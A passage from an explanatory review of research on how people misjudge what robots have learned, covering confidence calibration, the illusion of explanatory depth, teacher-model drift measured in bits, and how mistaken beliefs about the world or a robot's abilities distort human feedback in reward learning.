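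Two more recent studies also compare what people like with what helps them. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the summaries that helped people answer more questions also got higher ratings. These results are averages, so they don't show that the people who gave the highest ratings understood the most. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, only an estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether a robot would succeed, to 61.9% correct. Some participants still preferred real data from earlier trials, which one called "crucial".

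### Experts checking a robot's rules

Engineers sometimes write a robot's requirements in formal logic, which states exactly what must be true and when. One rule might require the robot to stay out of certain squares during its first 20 steps, and another might require it to reach a flag at some point. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what such rules allow. They looked at 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

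In one experiment, 62 people each checked 30 sets of rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average. The first answer was correct for half of the rule sets, so someone who always gave it without reading the rules would have averaged about 50%.

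People's confidence barely depended on whether they were right. Their confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, though the difference was statistically detectable. The 13 people who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence didn't show which of their answers to trust. They did have some reason to feel surer overall, because familiarity with formal methods correlated with higher scores (0.28).

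Many of the mistakes were false approvals. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, without checking whether the rules also allowed a losing one. The arm's owner could make the same mistake with a list of weights by seeing that they allow a safe route and not checking whether they also allow the route over the laptop. Participants preferred rules written in English but were no more accurate with them.

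### A command the robot ignored

People can feel that a robot has responded to them when it has not. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 74 to 90 gave spoken commands to an assistive robot. In one version of each task, the robot paused after a command as if to process it, then carried on exactly as before.

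When the task was to move a scratching tool to a marked spot on the arm, people noticed that the robot was not obeying them, and at least three quarters rated their success at 2 or lower out of 7. When the task was to adjust how hard the robot pressed while wiping their arm with a cloth, at least three quarters rated their success at 5 or higher, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a robot that obeyed.

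Some people may have given high ratings because they liked the original pressure. But participants also reported feeling the changes they had asked for, so Wang and colleagues think people tend to believe a command has worked when its effect is hard to perceive. An owner who pushes the coffee arm a few centimetres away from the laptop could make the same mistake on the next run, because such a small change in route is hard to see.

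Visible behaviour can also lead people to underestimate how much a robot is learning. *Grounding Insight* (2026) reports that observers often mistake a robot's exploration for randomness, and quotes one who said, "The robot is not learning here at all". The study did not measure how confident observers were, but it suggests that people judge learning by visible success at the task, even though a robot can learn a lot from failed attempts.

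### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they had people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

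One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. The arm's owner knows how to push it and has seen it change course afterwards. This knowledge of how to operate the arm can easily feel like knowledge of what the arm has learned.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the illusion with an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. The explanations coloured each fact about a borrower according to how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and a 7 meant they thought they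 also understood how the facts interact.

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight of its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People online already rated their understanding above 4 after looking at 16 loan requests and the AI's predictions, with no explanation. In the test, they averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight, and the people with a researcher averaged 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.9.

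Taking the test did not significantly lower people's average ratings. The ratings fell when people saw their results, which suggests that they had not noticed their mistakes during the test. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only when a researcher was present. Those people spent nearly 11 minutes on it, compared with under seven for the people online, who may have written too hastily to reach the part they couldn't explain.

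When people rate their understanding lower after writing an explanation, they may not have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining the arm's behaviour might therefore make its owner less confident about everything, including things they had right. To check, a researcher could have some owners explain a zip instead and see whether their ratings of how well they understand the arm fall as far.

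Researchers also need to be careful with the related claim that the least able people overrate themselves most. Regression to the mean explains some of this effect, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes, though researchers disagree about how much. Regression to the mean can't explain why a whole group is overconfident on average.

### When confidence is a better guide

Confidence has tracked accuracy best when people rated their confidence in each answer and could work out at least some of the answers. This was true of the videos in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment and of the delivery-robot task in which people felt less sure about harder maps. People who checked formal rules also rated each answer, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so rating single answers is not enough. None of these experiments varied the conditions one at a time,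 so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

When an explanation is easy to read, people may mistakenly feel that they have understood the agent's goal. A sentence that describes the agent's next move, for example, is easy to follow. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people gave 48 answers that they were very confident about after reading such a sentence, and only 21% of those answers were right, which is no better than guessing.

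Telling people how they did can make their ratings of their own understanding somewhat more accurate. In the loan experiment, people's ratings fell after they saw their results, and the size of the fall depended on how many predictions they had got right, so it was more than a general loss of confidence. In the advice experiment, people saw the right answer and a running score after every question, but their ratings still correlated with accuracy at only 0.15. They could learn from this feedback how well they were doing without learning how the agent reasoned.

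An owner at home gets feedback every time the arm moves, but this feedback can strengthen a false belief. If an owner wrongly thinks the arm avoids laptops, and the laptop usually sits far from the arm's route, their predictions will keep coming true. They will reasonably become more confident, but their prediction will still be wrong when someone leaves the laptop in the way.

### What ratings are good for

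People's own reports are the best source on some things, such as how hard a task felt. In the information-bottleneck study, participants rated their workload higher when the explanations were more complex, which no test of understanding would have revealed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a sensible study design for 70 people. It uses questions to test whether they can find the cause of an agent's failure, and measures satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.

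Ratings can also show whether people want to keep using a robot. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), people enjoyed talking to a robot more when it volunteered information about what it could do, and most were willing to use it again. Their ratings of how easy it was to use did not differ significantly. This may be because people who have never used a robot have nothing to compare it with, which would also make it hard to judge how well they understand it.

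All 18 participants in the study by Wang and colleagues preferred a robot that replied to their commands over a silent one that made the same kinds of changes to its motion. They also agreed more strongly that they could tell what had changed when the robot replied, but the study did not test whether they could. One participant expected the replies to become "annoying" over time, which would be useful for a designer to know regardless of how well people understood the robot.

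Low ratings matter even when they are inaccurate, because an owner who feels lost may stop teaching the arm. But an explanation may have helped even if ratings stay flat, since people can teach better without feeling more confident.

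## What does a teacher's outdated picture of the robot cost in teaching?

A teacher with an outdated picture of the robot needs more lessons, because some of them cover things the robot has already learned. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, teachers who had lost track of a robot's state needed over a third more lessons than teachers who always knew it. The robot still learned faster from them than by choosing its own questions. In experiments with people, teachers gave slightly better lessons when the robot told them what it had learned.

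### Counting a lesson in bits

Suppose Hana wants her arm to avoid the laptop, keep the mug low and keep it upright. The arm doesn't yet know whether any of these matters, which leaves eight equally likely objectives, from "none of them matters" to "all three do". A lesson showing that the laptop matters rules out four of the eight. Halving the possibilities is worth one bit, so the arm needs three bits to get from eight objectives to one. In general, a lesson delivers

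b = log₂(objectives left before the lesson / objectives left after it)

If Hana repeats the laptop lesson, the arm has four objectives before it and four after it. The repeat delivers log₂(1), or 0 bits.

Hana would not normally repeat a lesson she remembered giving. But suppose her partner Ivan taught the arm about the laptop while she was at work. The arm has four objectives left and Hana thinks it has eight, so she expects a laptop lesson to deliver one bit when it will deliver none. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this teacher-model drift in bits too:

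D = log₂(objectives the teacher thinks are left / objectives actually left)

Here D is log₂(8/4), or 1 bit. D is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's belief (θ_R as a probability distribution) and the teacher's model of that belief (θ_H). This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In Mirenzi and Admoni's setting, an objective is a list of weights that can take any values, so D compares the sizes of two regions of possible weights instead of two counts.

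### How much drift can take away

Mirenzi and Admoni prove a limit on the damage:

b ≥ b_T − D

where b_T is the number of bits the teacher expects the lesson to deliver. The proof relies on the fact that everything the arm still considers possible is also on Hana's longer list. After any lesson, the arm therefore has at most as many objectives left as Hana thinks it has. If she plans a lesson to cut her list from eight to two, the arm will also end up with two at most. But it started with four, so the lesson may deliver only one bit instead of two.

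That happens if Hana's lesson covers both the laptop and the mug's height. If she instead teaches the arm to keep the mug upright, the arm gets the one bit she expects, because Ivan's lesson had nothing to do with that. Drift is harmful only when the teacher's next lesson overlaps with what she missed.

Drift changes in three ways. A lesson the teacher doesn't see raises it by the number of bits the robot gains. The teacher's own lesson changes it by b − b_T, so drift falls by whatever part of the lesson is wasted. The robot can also lower drift with an understanding statement, a message about what it has learned. If the statement is true of everything the robot still considers possible, drift falls by the number of bits the statement removes from the teacher's model.

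| Event | Objectives the arm has left | Objectives Hana thinks it has left | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
| Ivan teaches "avoid the laptop" | 4 | 8 | 1 bit |
| Ivan teaches "keep the mug low" | 2 | 8 | 2 bits |
| Hana teaches "avoid the laptop" | 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| The arm tells Hana it has learned to keep the mug low | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

Hana's redundant lesson and the arm's statement each lower drift by one bit, but the lesson takes a turn she could have used to teach the arm to keep the mug upright. A statement is useful only if it tells the teacher something she doesn't know. If the arm had told Hana about the laptop after that lesson, the statement would have been true, but drift would have stayed at 1 bit.

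### Where the mathematics stops working

The proofs assume that the teacher's answers are all correct and that each lesson rules out some objectives completely and leaves the rest equally likely. Mirenzi and Admoni's simulated robot instead lowered the probability of objectives that conflicted with a lesson, without ruling them out. The simulations can therefore test whether drift slows teaching, but not the exact number of bits.

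The bound gives no information when drift is at least as large as the number of bits the teacher expects. After Ivan's two lessons, D is 2. If Hana then teaches the arm to keep the mug upright, the bound guarantees at least 1 − 2 = −1 bits, which is no help because a lesson can never deliver less than zero. Her lesson actually delivers its full bit. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that the bound will often be uninformative when several people teach different things, and they use it only to show that drift can't help.

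The mathematics covers only teachers who underestimate what the robot has learned, which is a more serious limit for the arm's owner. If Hana thinks the arm already avoids the laptop when it doesn't, her list leaves out objectives the arm hasn't ruled out, and the divergence becomes infinite. The bound and the rules for how drift changes then don't apply to her, though overestimating may be the more dangerous mistake. Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that biased reasoning can produce such errors and that their method would need to be extended to handle them.

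### Four teachers and one robot

In the simulations, four teachers took turns teaching one robot, giving two lessons per turn. Each lesson was a pair of options with the better one marked. The teachers knew the true objective but saw only their own lessons, so each teacher's model of the robot was out of date by their next turn. Mirenzi and Admoni measured how many lessons the robot needed before the feature weights it considered possible had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true weights. They ran 50 trials with between 10 and 30 features, and the number of lessons grew in proportion to the number of features.

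| Who chooses the lessons | Lessons per feature | Lessons for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, by asking questions | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who always know the robot's state | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers who see only their own lessons | 1.1 | 22 |
| The same teachers, with tailored statements | about 0.95 | 19 |

With 20 features, good teachers save the robot 16 rounds, but they lose six of those when their picture of the robot drifts out of date. The robot recovers about half of that loss by estimating what the teacher believes and choosing the statement that would correct the most. Mirenzi and Admoni also tried a simpler statement based on the robot's average belief, without accounting for what the teacher already knows. It helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more, teachers did no better than with no statement, and sometimes did worse.

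The simulated teachers could calculate the best lesson exactly and never misread a statement, so a real household would probably gain less from either kind of statement. The proofs also don't predict the size of the gain. They show that a robot choosing its own questions needs more questions as the number of features grows, but for 20 features the guaranteed minimum is between four and five, while the simulated robot needed 32.

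### Setting a table with a hidden helper

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants could see a picture of the correct arrangement, so they knew the true objective. In each lesson they built two arrangements, one better than the other. They took turns with a simulated helper that always had access to what the robot had learned, and a screen hid the helper's lessons from them. Everyone taught under three conditions (no statements, simple statements and tailored statements) and gave eight lessons in each.

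A statement also consisted of two arrangements, with one marked as better. For example, the robot might show that it had learned to put the cup to the right of the plate, and the participant could then teach it that the cup also belonged behind the plate. Before each lesson, participants had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." or answer "not sure".

With tailored statements, the robot's final weights were closer to the true ones than with no statements (d_z = 0.30) or with simple statements (d_z = 0.24). d_z is the average difference within each person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would do better with tailored statements than with none, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both effects are small, but chance alone would rarely produce them (p = 0.006 and p = 0.018).

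The robot's final weights also depended on the helper's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni isolated the participants' contribution by adding up how much the robot's regret fell during each person's lessons. By this measure, participants taught better with tailored statements than with none (d_z = 0.24), but not significantly better than with simple ones (d_z = 0.07, p = 0.48). With 101 people, a result of 0.07 is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 0.27. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring, but it is weak evidence that tailoring the statements made people teach better.

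It is also unclear whether the statements gave people a more accurate picture of the robot. After each turn, participants rated how much the robot had learned about each object's location, which could have served as a test of θ_H. But the results section reports only what the robot learned, not how accurate the ratings were. People may have understood the robot better, or they may just have taught whatever the latest statement left out. A researcher could find out by comparing each rating with the robot's uncertainty about that object at the time.

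### How a lone teacher loses track

Hana could also misjudge what the arm has learned if she taught every lesson herself. Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that looks for two common reasoning errors in its teacher. One is the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and expect things that fit what one already believes.

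Their card-sorting task shows why representativeness leads to poor lessons. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. In one rule, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2 and green cards can go in either. There are 24 rules of this kind. Suppose the teacher starts by putting a card with one solid red diamond in bin 1. Elimination leaves 16 rules, including some about shape, number or fill.

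A teacher thinking about "red" may next put a single solid red oval in bin 1. This card fits the rule but leaves 14 of the 16 rules possible, a gain of 0.2 bits. A red card with a different shape, number and fill would leave 10. A green card that differs from the first in every way would leave 8, a gain of one bit. The green card is the best choice of the three but resembles the rule least, so a teacher who relies on resemblance will tend to overlook it. This teacher will also overestimate how many rules the learner has ruled out.

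Confirmation bias affects how the teacher interprets the learner's replies. Someone teaching a rule about red and blue expects replies about red and blue, so a reply about diamonds may seem to show that the learner hasn't understood. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* describes how even a learner that is doing well can give this impression. If it chooses its replies only to gain information, it may repeat itself or change the subject, and the teacher may reteach something it has already mastered. If it leaves out how sure it is, the teacher may instead overestimate what it has learned. For example, "Reds belong in Pile 1" sounds certain, but the learner may not have ruled out that the pile is for diamonds.

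### Better lessons without more confidence

In Callaghan and colleagues' experiment, 30 people each taught three versions of the learner. The first modelled its teacher's beliefs and gave a two-part reply when it detected a probable mistake. For example, it might tell the teacher that the lesson seemed to be about shape, but that it hadn't yet ruled out a rule about fill. The second also gave two-part replies when the model detected a mistake, but they described only the learner's own uncertainty. The third gave such replies at random moments.

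Callaghan and colleagues scored each card by dividing the information it gave the learner by the information the best available card would have given. After two-part replies, people chose more informative cards with the version that addressed their apparent mistake than with the other two. The timing of the two-part replies also mattered. Ordinary one-part replies had the same form in all three versions, but people chose better cards after them with the two versions that timed two-part replies to suspected mistakes than with the random one.

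The benefit was less clear over a whole session. People needed fewer cards to finish with the first version than with the second (p < 0.044), but the overall comparison between the three was only marginally significant. Callaghan and colleagues also counted the cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule, which is a fairly direct sign of an outdated picture. This number did not differ significantly, although people earned a bonus for stopping at the right time. They suspect that the task was too simple to produce larger differences.

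Participants rated the replies that addressed their mistakes as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others), but they were not significantly more confident that they had understood what the learner knew. The mismatch between feeling and performance found in calibration studies can therefore also occur when people teach better without noticing.

Richter and colleagues found something similar in their puzzle experiment. Teachers who received feedback on whether the robot had learned what they intended taught it 10.5 of 13 concepts on average. Teachers who received feedback only on whether it had learned anything taught it 9.5, and those with no feedback taught it 8.9. The difference between the two kinds of feedback was only just significant, and only in a one-sided test. All three groups tended to disagree that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, with averages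 between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5.

A robot that tailors its statements to its teacher's beliefs first has to work out what those beliefs are, and people's actions are an unreliable guide. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. Participants knew which behaviour to expect. Software identified the right belief from their moves alone in 45% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. It mostly confused beliefs that call for the same action, such as expecting the robot to stand still or to head for a fixed spot, since either robot is safe to pass closely. Similarly, if Hana teaches the arm about the laptop, the arm can't tell whether she thinks it knows nothing or thinks it knows everything else.

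### Thinking the robot knows more than it does

A teacher who overestimates the learner stops too soon. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues studied this with human learners in *When teaching breaks down* (2018). Twenty people found out that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, then chose examples to teach this to others. They gave about eight examples each, and their average confidence that a learner would succeed was 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake in 31 questions.

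The teachers gave good examples, but the learners were considering possibilities the teachers had not thought of. Some wondered whether the distance between the blocks mattered, or whether the letters had to spell a word. Aboody and colleagues fed the examples to a simulated learner. When it considered only 30 simple rules, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough to find the right one, but only five teachers had given enough when it considered 120 rules, which takes two more bits to narrow down. Other learners saw the same examples after learning about similar machines, which made the stranger ideas less plausible. Of these learners, 75% could explain the rule, compared with 52% of those who had not learned about similar machines.

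In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of cleaning and medication robots and asked how they would help each one learn. Some of the 204 answers proposed leaving the robot alone because it seemed to have mastered the task. One person wrote, "I think the robot has it all." The participants never taught a robot, so their answers are stated intentions and don't measure how often people would stop teaching too early.

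Robots can encourage both kinds of mistake. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* reviews 20 studies and reports that scripted gaze and movement have led people to adapt their demonstrations to robots that were not learning. In another of the studies, people gave more redundant demonstrations to an agent that learned only after the demonstrations ended than to agents that learned along the way and asked for examples. The 20 studies come from a single reference list, so they don't show how common these problems are.

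A teacher can also misjudge how fast the robot learns. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, analysed a learner that multiplies a hypothesis's score by 1 − η each time an example contradicts it. If η is 1, a single contradicting example eliminates the hypothesis. Suppose Hana thinks η is 0.9 but it is really 0.5. After two examples that contradict a wrong hypothesis, she thinks its score has fallen to 1% of its original value, but it is still at 25%. It would take seven such examples in total to bring the score down to 1% or lower.

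Devidze and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the learner's starting knowledge do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of each hypothesis's starting probability is within 10% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.22 times the error the teacher was aiming for. Mistakes about the learning rate have no such limit and can, in the worst case, leave the learner wrong at least half the time. The guarantee for starting knowledge disappears if the teacher rules out a hypothesis the learner considers plausible, as many of Aboody and colleagues' teachers seem to have done.

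Devidze and colleagues found that the main cause of failure was stopping at the wrong time, and they suggest that teachers check the learner's actual progress instead of relying on their own estimate. For Hana, that would mean testing the arm with the laptop in its way before she decides it has learned enough. Checking takes effort, which a robot can reduce by asking questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people who taught a household robot about their belongings reported that keeping track of what it didn't know was less of a burden when it asked them questions, though their overall workload did not differ significantly. The questions could still leave them unsure whether the robot needed more teaching.

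## Do wrong beliefs about the world or the robot's abilities distort feedback too?

Yes, people can give misleading feedback even when they know exactly what they want and what the robot has learned, because they are wrong about what will happen when the robot acts. Most learning methods assume that people know how the world works, so θ_R encodes their mistakes about the world as preferences.

### A safe route that looks dangerous

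Suppose Jonas's robot arm can carry his coffee through the middle of the table or along the edge, which is a metre shorter. He gives a weight of 0.6 to each metre saved and −10 to a dropped mug. The gripper never slips, but Jonas thinks it would drop the mug on one in five runs along the edge. He therefore values the edge route at 0.6 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.4 and the middle route at 0, so he picks the middle when the arm prompts him to compare them.

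The arm interprets his answer as if he knew that the gripper never slips. On that assumption the routes differ only in length, so it infers that he prefers longer ones. With β set to 5, someone with a weight of −0.6 on shortness would pick the middle route 95% of the time, and someone with Jonas's real weight would pick it 5% of the time. One answer therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong weight by 20, and a second identical answer raises the factor to 400.

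More feedback makes the error worse, because Jonas makes the same choice every time. A model that allows for random mistakes in his judgment can't average the error out. The arm may then also take a longer path in places where Jonas sees no danger.

### Changing what people believe about the ground

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether real feedback depends on such beliefs. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The ground looked like dry grass for some people and ice for others. Partway through, each person read a randomly chosen message saying either that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and Elfie could slip off.

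Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran along the edge. After that they played three games in random order. In one they picked the better of two paths, in another they dragged points on a path to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie partway and forced a new plan. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by whether the resulting paths were closer to the best path on slippery ground or on stable ground. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't find out whether the message was true.

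People who read that the ground was safe gave feedback that favoured paths nearer the edge. The goal was the same for everyone and the messages were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that what people are told about the world changes their feedback.

### How much of the effect went through the belief?

The message could have affected feedback by changing what people believed about slipping, or in some other way. Mediation analysis is meant to separate the two. Path a is the effect of the message on the belief, and path b is how strongly the belief predicts feedback among people who read the same message. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, the part that goes through the belief. The rest of the message's effect on feedback is the direct effect, c′.

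| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message to belief (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Belief to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The effects on feedback are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the "safe" message moved feedback towards the paths for stable ground. The average indirect effect was −0.460 (95% interval −0.649 to −0.283), a little under half of the total effect.

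Path b is the weak point because Shaheen and colleagues randomised the message but could only measure the belief. A cautious person might both rate a slip as likely and choose long routes out of habit, which would make path b look strong even if the belief had no effect. They adjusted for an earlier rating and for a route each person planned before reading the message, which should remove some, but probably not all, of this problem.

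The rating could also have biased the result in the other direction. It was a single answer on a five-point scale, and people with the same belief may have chosen different numbers. Such noise usually weakens path b and leaves more of the total in the direct effect, so some of the direct effect may be belief that the rating failed to capture. Participants may also have simply obeyed the messages, since one began "BE CAREFUL!" and the other began "Relax". A stronger design would change the belief in several ways, such as with a message, a video of someone slipping, or a table of past accidents, and check whether feedback always shifts in proportion to the belief.

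Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. An engineer therefore can't count on avoiding the distortion by replacing comparisons with corrections, although the study doesn't show that wrong beliefs distort all three equally. The study's messages were also blunter than most misconceptions people have about a real kitchen.

### How wrong could the learned reward be?

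The experiment measured feedback but did not train a robot on it, so it does not show how large the resulting error in θ_R would be. In theory, that error has no useful limit. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that standard methods for inferring a reward from behaviour guarantee almost nothing if the person's beliefs about the world differ even slightly from those the method assumes. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reaches the same conclusion for all three standard models of human choice.

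Suppose the mug could slide left or right when the arm sets it down, and a person would gain 1,000 if it slid left and lose 1,000 if it slid right. If the person thinks the two are equally likely, they are indifferent to setting the mug down, so the arm concludes that doing so is worth nothing to them. But if the real chance of sliding left is 51%, setting it down is worth 20 on average. The arm's mistake grows without limit as the stakes rise, even though the person's belief is still off by only one percentage point.

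Few people have such extreme and finely balanced preferences about where a mug slides. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found a milder effect in simulations, where people underestimated the risk of moving in an unintended direction, which happened on 30% of moves. The error in the inferred reward was small when this false belief changed their behaviour only slightly, and it grew as their behaviour moved further from what an accurate belief would have produced. The proof covers every possible reward function. Limiting a robot arm to a few sensible features rules out many of the worst cases, but this protects it only if the remaining reward functions include the person's real objective.

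### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Jonas underrated his arm, but overrating a robot can be more dangerous, because people may then teach it to do things it can't do reliably. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of behaviours and an agent trains on their answers. Its example is a car that can take a road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better only if the car can copy the drive accurately and keep driving well afterwards.

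Their model keeps the usual assumption that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α·S), with α in the role of β, but it scores each behaviour by

S = Σ γᵗ·A(sₜ, aₜ)

A is the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the agent would get by taking it than by acting as it usually does. The person works this out for the agent they imagine, which may drive much better than the real one. As before, γ discounts later steps.

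Suppose a risky move leads to a point where the agent either gains 1 or loses 1, and a safe move earns 0. Two people want the same thing but have different beliefs about how often the agent succeeds. One thinks it succeeds 80% of the time, so they value the risky move at 0.6 and, with α at 5, prefer it with a probability of 95%. The other knows that it really succeeds 30% of the time, so they value the risky move at −0.4 and prefer it with a probability of 12%.

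Dandekar and colleagues also limit the damage. Let δ be the gap between the value a person gives an action and the value they would give it under the ideal belief, meaning the belief whose answers would produce the best trained agent. Then

reward after training ≥ best achievable reward − δ/(1 − γ)

If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 20. This limit assumes that the agent meets the misjudged situation at every step. If that situation accounts for only 5% of its discounted time, the limit falls to 1. The proof also assumes that the person gives noiseless answers about single steps, that the agent follows all of them, and that the person misjudges only one action in a situation. If the person overrates a bad action by δ and underrates the best one by δ, the agent can lose up to twice as much.

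### When an accurate belief was not the best one

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people on a seven-by-seven grid that had a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, which stood in for any limit on its abilities. When the simulated people compared behaviours, they assumed a rate for the agent, which might not be the true one. The table shows the average reward after training.

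| Rate that people assumed | No random moves | Real rate 0.1 | Real rate 0.3 | Real rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The matching belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the real rate was 0.1, people who knew this produced an agent that earned 1.47, while people who thought it never made random moves produced one that earned 3.11. This is consistent with the theory, which defines the ideal belief by its results rather than its accuracy. But a researcher who scores people on whether they know a robot's error rate may give the highest score to someone whose feedback trains the robot less well.

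A larger mistake did not always do more harm either. For the agent that made half its moves at random, assuming a rate of 0.1 was worse than assuming 0.

### A video of good driving or a crash

The same researchers then showed people a simulated self-driving car. One group watched it obey the rules and overtake smoothly, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious in each pair. After the researchers filtered for attention and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

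People who had seen the crash favoured cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would favour caution more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the study can't show whether the difference came mainly from one video or partly from each.

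The filtering weakens the result. Only 146 of the 259 people passed the checks, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. A video of a crash could change which answers people feel sure about, and the remaining answers would then differ between groups even if nobody's preferences had changed. The video could also remind people how bad crashes are, which would change how much they care about safety but not their opinion of the car.

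Dandekar and colleagues checked beliefs by asking which skills the car still needed and having GPT-4 rate each reply for safety. The replies were more negative after the crash. But someone who has just watched a car hit an obstacle might mention obstacles without having a settled view of what the car can do.

### A test that misses the error

Jonas could answer every test of θ_H correctly. He can say that his robot arm prefers short routes, give the right weight and predict that it will follow the edge. He would still teach it the wrong thing because he is mistaken about the gripper. A researcher who tested only his beliefs about the objective would conclude that he understands the robot, and would find his feedback bizarre.

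Finding the mistake takes separate questions, each with its own ground truth.

| Belief about | Question | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Which of these two routes would the arm choose? | The arm's weights and planner |
| The arm's abilities | In ten runs along the edge, how often would it drop the mug? | Counted drops |
| The world | If the mug tipped over here, would coffee reach the laptop? | A trial with water |

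Asking people how many drops they expect is better than asking how "likely" a drop is, because the researcher can compare the number with what the arm does.

In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) scored beliefs about abilities in this way. In six countries, 9,341 people watched videos of robots and judged what each one could do. The real footage came from the institute where Nakajima works, so roboticists who had worked on the demonstrations could help set the right answers. Among people who saw the videos without any explanation, 46.1% of answers about whether a robot could do its task outside a laboratory were right, as were 27.9% of answers about which other tasks it could do. People tended to overestimate the robots, and owners may well bring such beliefs to their first lesson.

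The wording of a question also determines which belief the answer reflects. *RENEW* (2026) considers a maze-solving agent whose model of the world wrongly predicts that it can pass through walls. People asked which path they prefer may choose one through a wall because it is faster, but they will reject that path if asked which one is physically possible.

### Inferring the belief along with the reward

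Engineers could have the arm estimate what Jonas believes and interpret his feedback accordingly, instead of correcting him. This is difficult because different beliefs and wishes can produce the same choices. All three versions of Jonas below value the edge route at −1.4 and would answer the arm's question the same way.

| Chance of a drop, as Jonas sees it | Cost of a drop to him | What the edge route is worth to him if the real chance is 10% |
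|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 10 | −0.4 |
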